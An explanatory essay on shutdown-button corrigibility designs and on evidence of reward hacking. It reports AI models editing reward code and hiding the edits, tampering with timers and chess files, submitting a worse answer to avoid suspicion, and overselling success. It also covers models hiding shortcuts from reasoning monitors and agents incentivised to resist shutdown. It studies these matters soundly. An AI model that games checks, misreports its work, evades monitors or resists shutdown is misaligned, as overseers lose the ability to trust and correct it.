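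Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this causal indifference and find that it has another advantage over Armstrong's compensation. The agent now cares how well a shutdown would go, because the second term counts that directly. If q is one half, the agent will accept a loss of 1 under its normal goal to avoid a loss of 1,000 in a shutdown, so it will write the software that can stop the machinery.

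A causally indifferent agent still has no particular reason to tell people what they need to know to use the button well. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces an agent that properly submits to shutdown only under further assumptions, including that people remain *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. They offer an algorithm that makes vigilance a requirement, but its definition uses the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, designers who knew that function could simply have the AI maximise it.

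Armstrong's *The best value indifference method (so far)* describes a way to give a real agent an objective about an intervention that usually doesn't happen. A hidden mechanism has a tiny probability of jamming the button and another tiny probability of pushing it down. The agent's objective counts only those cases, in which nothing the agent does to the operators can affect the button.

Taylor identified two problems with this. One is that the agent will make bad bets. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operators try to press the button, and the button stays up. They almost certainly didn't try, but the agent cares only about cases in which the button would have stayed up anyway, so it acts as if there were a 10% chance that they tried and failed. It would accept a bet that wins $20 if they tried and loses $1 if they didn't, because it calculates an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 ×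 1 = $1.10, but it would lose the dollar almost every time.

The other, more dangerous problem is that the agent has a reason to manipulate people in advance so that they won't resist. People who press a stop button and find that it doesn't work will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombing it, and those are the cases the agent plans for. Promising not to attack an AI whose button had failed would be a poor solution, because nobody could be confident that people would keep the promise.

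### Correcting for bias

*The best value indifference method (so far)* tries to avoid both problems by correcting only the agent's probabilities for which goal it should pursue, not its beliefs about the world. If an action would shift those probabilities on average, the method shifts them back.

Suppose the water plant's AI gives carrying on and shutting down a probability of 0.5 each. If it showed the operators a misleading report, its probability for carrying on would become either 0.8 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average would be 0.7, so the report has a bias of 0.2. The method subtracts 0.2 from each result, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. The AI can still learn from how the operators react, but it can't raise the average.

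Larger biases need a different correction. Suppose the operators' answer will settle the matter, and the report makes them 90% likely to say "carry on". Subtracting the bias of 0.4 would leave 0.6 after that answer and −0.4, which isn't a valid probability, after the other. The method instead finds the closest valid probabilities that have an expected value of 0.5, which are 5/9 and 0. An AI that has manipulated its operators into telling it to carry on will still give a weight of 4/9 to shutting down.

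That AI no longer does quite what the operators tell it to do. Armstrong accepts that such differences can accumulate, but expects them to discourage manipulation, because the AI will usually do better when people agree with its goal.

The correction uses the real chance of winning throughout, so an agent no longer acts as if linking the button to the ticket could make a lottery win likely. But the agent can still have a reason to build the arm. Suppose a press is 50% likely, shutting down is worth 4, and carrying on is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the press is independent of the coin, the agent expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5. If the agent arranges for a press after tails and prevents one after heads, a press is still 50% likely, so there is no bias to correct, but the agent now expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. Unriggable learning has the same weakness, which is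 why the chess-playing agent could gain by swapping its rewards. Armstrong says that extending the correction from bias to influence turns it into the counterfactual method.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau also studied a more limited property, *interruptibility*, in agents that learn by trial and error. As Arbital explains, a Q-learning agent estimates the value of each situation from the best action available in it. Interruptions don't lower that estimate, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. This works because the agent has no concept of being interrupted, but a more general AI would probably have one.

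### Calculating the compensation at the moment of the press

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps Armstrong's idea of compensation but calculates it later. If the button goes down when the world is in state x, the agent receives

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

where V_N(x) is what it could have expected from its normal goal from that point on, and V_S(x) is what it can expect from the shutdown goal. In the coin example, the coin has landed before the arm presses the button. After tails, the normal goal is worth 0, so the compensated shutdown is worth 0 too. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching.

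The change also avoids a technical fault in the earlier formula. If the agent is certain that someone will press the button, its expectation given no press is undefined, because "no press" then has zero probability.

Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. The factory makes ten cars per step, and the agent can give up one car to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. With the correction, it made petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric cars after the press, and never lobbied.

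Another simulation offered the agent a gamble that came with a free button-pressing arm. The agent would make 20 cars if it won and none if it lost, and the arm would press the button after a loss. An agent with the earlier compensation took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60%, just as it would have without the arm. But it accepted the arm along with the gamble, so it sometimes caused its own button to be pressed. Holtman's answer is to make sure that the agent must give something up to get an arm, which it won't do if it gains nothing from the arm.

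Before the button is pressed, this agent also plans as if it never will be. In one run, the agent invested in improving the petrol line one step before the press and never used the improved line. It wouldn't give up a single car to save the equipment it would need to make electric cars later. Holtman fixed this failure to preserve equipment by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the shutdown goal could no longer reach a minimum value.

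Holtman argues that, with this penalty, the design meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements under certain conditions. One condition is that the agent's surroundings respond the same way whichever reward function it has. Otherwise, the agent could build a device that would sabotage an agent with only the shutdown goal. The device would never harm the real agent, but it would reduce V_S in the calculation and so increase the compensation. Holtman gives a revised formula that prevents this.

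The requirement about building other agents has weaker support. Holtman's shutdown goal counts only finished cars, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid building an unstoppable machine that makes engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer machines they can stop, because the agents' own plans may change. That seems plausible for most machines, but it is a prediction about what agents will find convenient, and the proof doesn't guarantee it.

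### The dispute over whether the problem is solved

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Soares, still describe the switching problem as open. According to Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important [IABED Resources]*, MIRI's confidence that the problem is hard actually comes from a concerted attempt to solve the toy version. MIRI objects that proposed solutions tend to make the AI act as if nobody could press the button. The AI would then have a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that button presses coincided with setbacks.

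A forum participant replies that Armstrong's compensation, with a known adjustment to prevent news management, fully solves the narrow problem of switching an AI's goals without giving it a reason to control the switch. In the participant's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button on Alice's radio transmitter, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. His pay is then adjusted for the difference in expected walking time from where he is. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

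Bob has no reason to press the button or to stop Alice from pressing it. A setback doesn't change this, because the payment accounts for any delay that has already happened. This is essentially Holtman's approach, and it addresses the complaint about terrifying the user. But it works only if the calculation matches what Bob knows. If he knows a shortcut that gets him to the cathedral in 20 minutes and the calculation is still based on 30, he gains £10 by having the button pressed.

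The participant acknowledges that Bob also won't spend even one minute on a route that would keep him close to both places. So the two sides disagree partly about what the problem is. The participant's solution removes the motive to control the button. Soares and colleagues also want an agent that prepares to obey the button and builds other agents that will obey it, and Bob has no reason to do either.

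Another participant argues that MIRI's failure doesn't justify much confidence that the problem is hard, because the 2015 paper considered only agents that maximise expected utility. Given any two outcomes, such an agent either prefers one or values them equally. The participant thinks MIRI had only weak reasons for this restriction.

### Agents that don't compare lives of different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops that restriction. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The agent might prefer to make more money in a three-step life, but it would have no preference between any three-step life and any four-step life.

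Having no preference between two lives of different lengths is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued them equally, an extra dollar in one would make it prefer that one. Thornley compares such an agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so when the mint has chocolate chips, although they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. To train this behaviour, designers would reward an agent less for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, without letting it see or remember the lengths it chose before. Thornley and colleagues have found that this works in simple agents.

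A real agent's actions affect how likely it is to have a short or long life. Suppose an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a longer life with three. If it uses up a paperclip to resist, it has a 10% chance of a short life with none and a 90% chance of a longer life with two. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. But for a life of either length, allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip than resisting, so Thornley's agent allows it.

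To make such agents useful, Thornley extends this into a rule called Neutrality+. The agent works out an action's expected utility given each possible length, then adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves as if it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. Armstrong's and Holtman's agents instead behave as if shutdown will never happen, so they will make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before those investments pay off.

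Thornley acknowledges that these agents can still manage the news, because they evaluate an action *given* each length. In one example, an agent earns $2 over its first two steps. If a coin lands heads, the agent earns nothing at the third step and shuts down at the fourth. If the coin lands tails, the agent will probably be shut down at the third step, but if it survives it earns another $3. Before the coin lands, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown after tails. Building it raises the overall chance of tails and survival from 10% to 40%.

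| Action | Expected dollars given shutdown at step 3 | Expected dollars given shutdown at step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Build the robot for free | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Build the robot for $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The robot makes the longer life look better because more of the longer lives include tails. So the agent builds the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley points out that an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can behave this way too, since it doesn't need to treat its own choice as evidence to do so.

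Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because once the coin has landed, resisting shutdown would use resources and gain it nothing it cares about. Commitments usually take resources too, and the agent will make any commitment in the way that uses the fewest, which will probably be easy to notice. In Thornley's example, the agent can build the robot secretly, or build it in full view with slightly fewer resources and a 99% chance that people will shut it down at once. It chooses to build in full view. If a commitment is hidden and takes few resources, Thornley thinks the agent will most likely commit to shutting itself down after everything but the best news, which is fairly harmless.

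The argument about the effort needed to make a commitment seems weaker for software than for robots, because a program might be able to commit itself with a few lines of code. Shutting down after bad news can also do harm. For example, an AI at a water plant that switched itself off whenever a pump failed would leave the operators without help when they most needed it.

News about the agent's own abilities creates a similar exception. An agent that resisted shutdown and survived might take this as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make many more paperclips in the longer life, which could give it a reason to resist. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

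Ignoring the probability of shutdown also makes these agents reckless. One of them would steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if stealing made it 99% likely to be shut down before it could earn another $100. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, because it wouldn't resist. That is an advantage over an agent that protects itself, but it only helps with mistakes that people notice and can survive.

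## What AI systems have done with logs, tests and scores

Most of the agents in the last section are theoretical designs or small simulations. Large language models already work with real files, tests and timers, and many have had the chance to change a record that determined their score. Developers first train these models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores the model's output. Most newer models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result.

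Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for any unintended way of getting a high score. Much of it involves no tampering with records. For example, a model may find the answers to a coding test online and submit code that actually passes. The most relevant cases here are those where a model changed a checklist, a timer, a test or its own report. A false record alone doesn't show why the model produced it, since the model may have made a mistake, imitated its training text, or followed a badly worded instruction.

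### From flattery to an edited reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns minor dishonesty will go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that it could game. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and then for praising work that didn't deserve it. The next task scored it on how many jobs a checklist showed as complete. Most of the jobs were unfinished, and the model learned to alter the checklist.

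The researchers used the final task only as a test and did not train the model on it. The model received a simple request in a folder that also held what looked like the program that computed its reward. It edited that program in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that had not gone through the sequence never edited the program in 100,000 trials.

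Random slips are a poor explanation for the edits, because at the same rate of about 1 in 730 the other model would have made around 137. Habit is a better explanation, because the researchers had already rewarded the model for editing a file that recorded its score, and a program that computes a score is a similar kind of file. The cover-ups are harder to explain as habit, though seven cases are limited evidence. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it edited its reward less often but did not stop.

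### Timers and chessboards

A year later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described tampering by models that had not been led through such a sequence. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 interfered with the scoring software's timing so that the program seemed faster than it was. The event was the program's running time, and the record was the timer's reading, which o3 changed.

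METR found that o3 engaged in reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests the rates differ because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. This fits the view that agents will falsify records when they know how the records affect their score and have access to them.

A programmer can accidentally spoil a timer, for example by removing a slow step that the measurement relied on. But when METR asked o3 whether its conduct had matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. METR also tried changing the instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

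| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may be due to chance. The round percentages would fit 20 runs of each version, and if that is the number METR ran, 80% and 95% differ by only three runs. But a badly stated task can't be the main explanation, because the model still hacked in most runs when METR had plainly told it not to.

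In chess, the wording seems to matter more. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 edited the file that stored the board. The model hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs.

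A chess position is a record of the moves so far, and editing the game file creates a position that those moves did not produce. But in a computer game, the position is just what the file contains. An instruction to win doesn't obviously forbid editing the file, so the models may have followed the instruction too literally.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions described an evaluation of the model's "ability" to beat the best chess programs. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one. After Hoang added a definition that limited a model's own ability to what it can work out from its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of the next five runs.

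Five runs can't establish that the problem has gone. A model that still used the engine 45% of the time would avoid it in all five runs about one time in 20. But a drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be due to chance, so the unclear wording probably caused much of the engine use. The wording is a weaker explanation for why the model didn't mention the engine afterwards. If the model interpreted the wording as allowing the engine, it had no reason to hide that use, although it may also have had no reason to mention it.

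### False accounts of the work

A model's report on its own work is also a record, and often the only one its user will read. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from METR's 2026 report on the risks of advanced models. An internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software. It did the task without that software and added code that erased the evidence of how it had reached its answer. That evidence would have shown that the model had disobeyed an instruction, which makes it less convincing that the model was only deleting leftover files, a habit it could have learned from programmers. METR's researchers did not think that any of the models could hide misconduct on a large scale.

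*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the system card for Claude Mythos, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. In that case, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

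The model gave up part of its score to make the rest believable. An agent that expects an audit may do better this way, for the same reason that the AI at the water plant may leave its log alone if the operators are likely to notice an edit. The written explanation rules out a simple mistake, and the task cannot be read as asking for a worse answer. The model may have been imitating people who add errors on purpose when they copy in exams, which it has probably read about in its training data, but an imitated cover-up would still deceive an auditor.

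Ordinary users also see false reports. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of real coding sessions. The study found high rates of "overselling", meaning false statements that a task had succeeded, and of weakening the processes that monitor or review code. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Error is a much more plausible explanation for overselling than for the Mythos case, because a model can misread a test result and sincerely report success.

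Error and dishonesty may also be hard to separate. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour this kind of reasoning even if the reward never evaluates it directly. If a model justifies a shortcut to itself and the shortcut scores well, training can reinforce both the shortcut and the justification. The model might then report something false that its own reasoning never identified as a lie.

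In many of the most serious incidents of 2026, models stole answers rather than altering records. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution. The models in these incidents did not have to falsify the log of what they submitted, but their scores were misleading records of what they could do unaided.

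### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the researchers had not trained it to do any of this. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of attempts. A detector weakened this way would have produced false records about later models too.

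Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which meant telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on its tests but showed much less of the other misconduct.

That result is hard to explain if reward alone determines what a model learns. The model cheated and was rewarded with or without permission, yet it learned different things in the two cases. One plausible explanation is that the model may have learned from human writing that people who cheat without permission tend to be dishonest in other ways, and come to imitate such a person. But Rogero reports that researchers still understand poorly why inoculation prompting works, and that others have found gaps in the protection it gives.

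An independent group repeated the experiments with openly available models and training tools. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking across a range of models. The wider misconduct was egregious in some tests but not consistent or frequent across all of them. General misconduct is therefore a less reliable result than the cheating itself, and probably depends on details of the model and its training.

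The group also trained some models with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. These models still learned to cheat, but wrote reasoning in which they appeared to be solving the problem properly, an effect the original study had not described. This may be because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the models had written before, so it incurred a smaller penalty.

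### A penalty on the written reasoning

Google saw a similar separation between a model's conduct and its reasoning in a training run that penalised what the model wrote while thinking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
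| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its conduct. If shortcuts in that record are penalized, the model can improve its score either by no longer taking them or by leaving them out of its reasoning. In this run, the model changed what it wrote but kept taking shortcuts.

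As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions. It would have mentioned 888 of the 1,000 shortcuts at the start and about 801 of the 1,260 at the end, so the number it left out would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have shown a 10% improvement, and one that counted hacking-related words would have shown a 61% improvement, even though the number of shortcuts had risen.

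Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning. The model in that run discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because models often learn to exploit a test as training goes on. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any model it released.

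These figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything. Reinforcement learning makes penalised text less likely, so the model could have stopped writing certain words without any plan to deceive its monitors. The result is the same for an operator who relies on the written reasoning. Rogero describes earlier OpenAI research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning similarly learned to obscure that reasoning while still hacking.

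Developers can make this mistake without noticing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier one had affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. This exposure makes the models' written reasoning weaker evidence of good conduct, but it doesn't prove that they learned to conceal anything, because the effect depends on what the reward function penalised.

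### Whether cheating is becoming rarer

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. According to Rogero, more capable models generally cheated more on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, with Claude models as the exception, but cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. Thaman found that a model that behaves well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions.

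A lower rate of detected cheating may mean that the models cheat less, or that training has taught them to evade their monitors. Baum analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As with the log at the water plant, breaking the rule benefits the agent only while the chance of discovery is low enough. Baum concludes that further training can make such a system less safe by lowering that chance, and that improving the monitor helps but does not remove the incentive to break the rule.

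Researchers can detect cheating without relying on a model's own account by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly. ImpossibleBench uses coding tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model that passes must have broken the instructions. A fall in cheating on such tasks is more convincing evidence of improvement than a fall in the number of confessions, although a model that recognises these tasks may behave better on them than elsewhere.

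### Whether reward becomes the goal

An AI that falsifies a record that determines its reward does not necessarily want the reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not be about reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While earning rewards, the robot mostly processes information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button, because its training didn't make it care about button presses.

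Turner disputes the common reply that training selects for high reward and so must select for agents that pursue it, arguing that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot always earned its reward in a blue room, training would favour an interest in blue walls by the same argument. An agent that already cares about clean floors would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it might change the agent so that it no longer cleaned.

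Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. By this definition, most of the cases above are weak evidence that the systems were reward optimizers. o3 may have tampered with the timer because training had strengthened a general habit of shortening measured times, without any reasoning about reward. An auditor would have a false timing under either explanation. Denison and colleagues' model left its reward program alone in more than 99.8% of trials, even after training that encouraged it to game its tasks, which is roughly what Turner would expect.

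Experiments by Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, bear more directly on the objection. They tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it *believes* the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. They did not put this information in the model's instructions, because a capable model may recognise such a test and do what it thinks the evaluators want. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

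The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader thought to reward finishing | Broke the promise: grader thought to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
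| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, when it already broke most of its promises. It became honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Across 14 other coding evaluations, models also increasingly followed the style they thought the grader preferred as training went on. Their responses changed little when the documents described disagreements that didn't involve a grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

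Error can't easily explain why the difference follows the grader's supposed preference in both directions. Vague instructions can't either, because both copies faced the same task. Imitation is harder to rule out, since the models' earlier training data included a lot of text about AI systems and rewards, but it doesn't by itself explain why the effect grew during reinforcement learning.

The results seem compatible with the account of how reward works in Turner's essay. On that account, training can strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward if the agent has them when it earns reward. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, though Turner acknowledged not having analysed that case. But the results count against the expectation that reward will have only a minor influence on what trained agents pursue. They come from versions of o3 without safety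 training, so they are weaker evidence about models that companies release.

They also leave open whether the models seek reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it follows its beliefs about the grader for any reason, including to protect some other goal from further training. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several goals that training could produce. A model might instead aim to have each of its actions reinforced, or to be deployed whatever reward it gets. These goals could lead to tampering with different records. A model that seeks reward has a reason to falsify whatever its grader reads. One that seeks deployment has a reason to falsify the results of safety tests its developers consult before a release, even if those tests carry no reward.

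## Whether trained AI systems treat the past as settled

A model that seeks reward may be rewarded for something it can no longer change. For example, an AI that the water plant's operators reward for clean water last year may publish the audit if it follows evidential decision theory (EDT), but not if it follows causal decision theory (CDT). Developers rarely choose between these theories directly, and the model learns whatever habits of choice their training method and scoring produce.

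### Repeating what has worked

The simplest way to learn from rewards is to repeat whatever actions were followed by high rewards in similar situations, a procedure often called the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that an agent that learns this way from a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up following evidential decision theory (EDT). The agent's average reward when it took an action is an estimate of its expected reward given that action, which EDT maximises. This average includes rewards that merely accompanied the action as well as rewards the action caused.

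If a predictor is right about 90% of an agent's choices in Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns $900,000 on average and taking both earns $101,000, so the agent will learn to take one. Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma on simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learned the act with the highest expected utility. They suggested looking to causal decision theory (CDT) for situations where this behavior is undesirable.

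The result depends on whether the correlation persists during training. Suppose a developer trains many versions of the water plant's program and pools their results. If careful versions publish more audits, the averages could be 85 for publishing and 50 for not publishing, as in the earlier example. But agents in training usually try some acts at random. If every version tossed a coin to decide whether to publish, publishing would no longer be a sign of carefulness. The water would have been clean 70% of the time either way, and the averages would be 65 for publishing and 70 for not publishing. The program would then learn not to publish. The correlation would remain if a predictor could foresee the coin tosses, or if a copy made the same tosses.

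### Values for actions and values for policies

A predictor who has read a program's code may know how often the program will take one box without knowing what it will do on a particular occasion. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such cases, in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it happens to take.

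One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of days, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. Once many such cars are on the road, people learn that the cars are timid and start cutting them off. The car can't discover this drawback by comparing one day with another, because other drivers are responding to its general policy.

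In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The expected rewards are:

Taking one box: 10p

Taking both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But suppose a learner starts out taking one box with probability p = 0.5. It finds that one box pays 5 on average and both boxes pay 10, so it takes both more often. When p has fallen to 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6. Taking both still pays 5 more, so the learner ends up always taking both and earning 5 instead of 10.

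Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available to an agent with that policy. Q-learning and SARSA meet these conditions if the agent keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable and small changes in its policy don't cause jumps in the rewards. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that stops exploring can get stuck on taking one box because it never learns how much taking both would have paid.

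In effect, these learners hold the prediction fixed when they compare actions, as a causalist would. They do this without any concept of causation, because the prediction barely changes while they try different actions.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy. Escaping him is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Damascus half the time and Aleppo half the time. An ε-greedy learner can't divide its choices evenly, because it takes whichever action looks best, apart from occasional random exploration. When it favours Damascus, Death goes there and Aleppo starts to look better, and the reverse happens when it favours Aleppo.

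A softmax learner can settle on a policy because it mixes its actions according to their estimated values. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, a learner that goes to Aleppo with probability a can expect 10 − 5a from Aleppo and 10a from Damascus. These values are equal when a is two thirds. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners never settle.

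The theorem about ratifiable policies and the law of effect seem to conflict because they concern learners that assign values to different things. Bell and colleagues point out that in earlier work the learner usually assigned values to whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that tries out whole policies gets 10 from always taking one box and 5 from always taking both, so it will take one.

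The same difference could matter at the water plant. Suppose a manager who had read the AI's code replaced the filters last year with a probability equal to the AI's probability of publishing an audit this year. The water is clean only if she replaced them. A learner that evaluates single acts will always find that not publishing is better by 5, so it will stop publishing and earn nothing. A learner that compares policies will publish every time and earn 95.

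### Scoring the act or the world

Because an AI in training usually has a grader, a decision theory can enter in two places. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an *approval-directed* agent, which chooses whatever will get the highest score from an overseer. The score is an estimate of some utility U that depends on the history of the world. After the agent has done act a and the overseer has made an observation o, the overseer can calculate the score in either of two ways:

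EDT overseer: E[U | a, o]

CDT overseer: E[U | do(a), o]

As with the stop button, the *do* operator treats the act as set from outside. The agent then uses its own decision theory to choose the act with the highest expected score.

If the overseer observes enough of the world to determine the value of U, the act adds no information and both formulas give the same score. The agent is then in effect maximising U, and its own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer observes only the act, the score is an effect of the act. EDT and CDT agents will then agree about which act scores best, so the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does.

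At the water plant, suppose clean water last year is worth 100 and publishing costs 5. With the earlier probabilities, the possibilities are:

| Basis of the score | Score for publishing | Score for not publishing | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test of last year's water | 95 or −5 | 100 or 0 | Publishes | Doesn't publish |
| The act alone, valued by EDT | 85 | 50 | Publishes | Publishes |
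| The act alone, valued by CDT | 65 | 70 | Doesn't publish | Doesn't publish |

In the second row, a CDT agent manages the news its overseer receives. It doesn't think publishing affects last year's water, but publishing does raise its score.

Once the AI has published, a human overseer who believes in causal decision theory (CDT) also thinks the water was probably clean, so her honest estimate is 85. If she gives that score, she will train the AI to behave like an evidentialist. To avoid this, she has to give 65, which she considers inaccurate.

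Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the AI's choices should have the overseer assign the score before observing anything new about the world. Oesterheld acknowledges that this makes the score less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer bases the score on both the AI's action and its own observations, designers need to align both the overseer's decision theory and the AI's.

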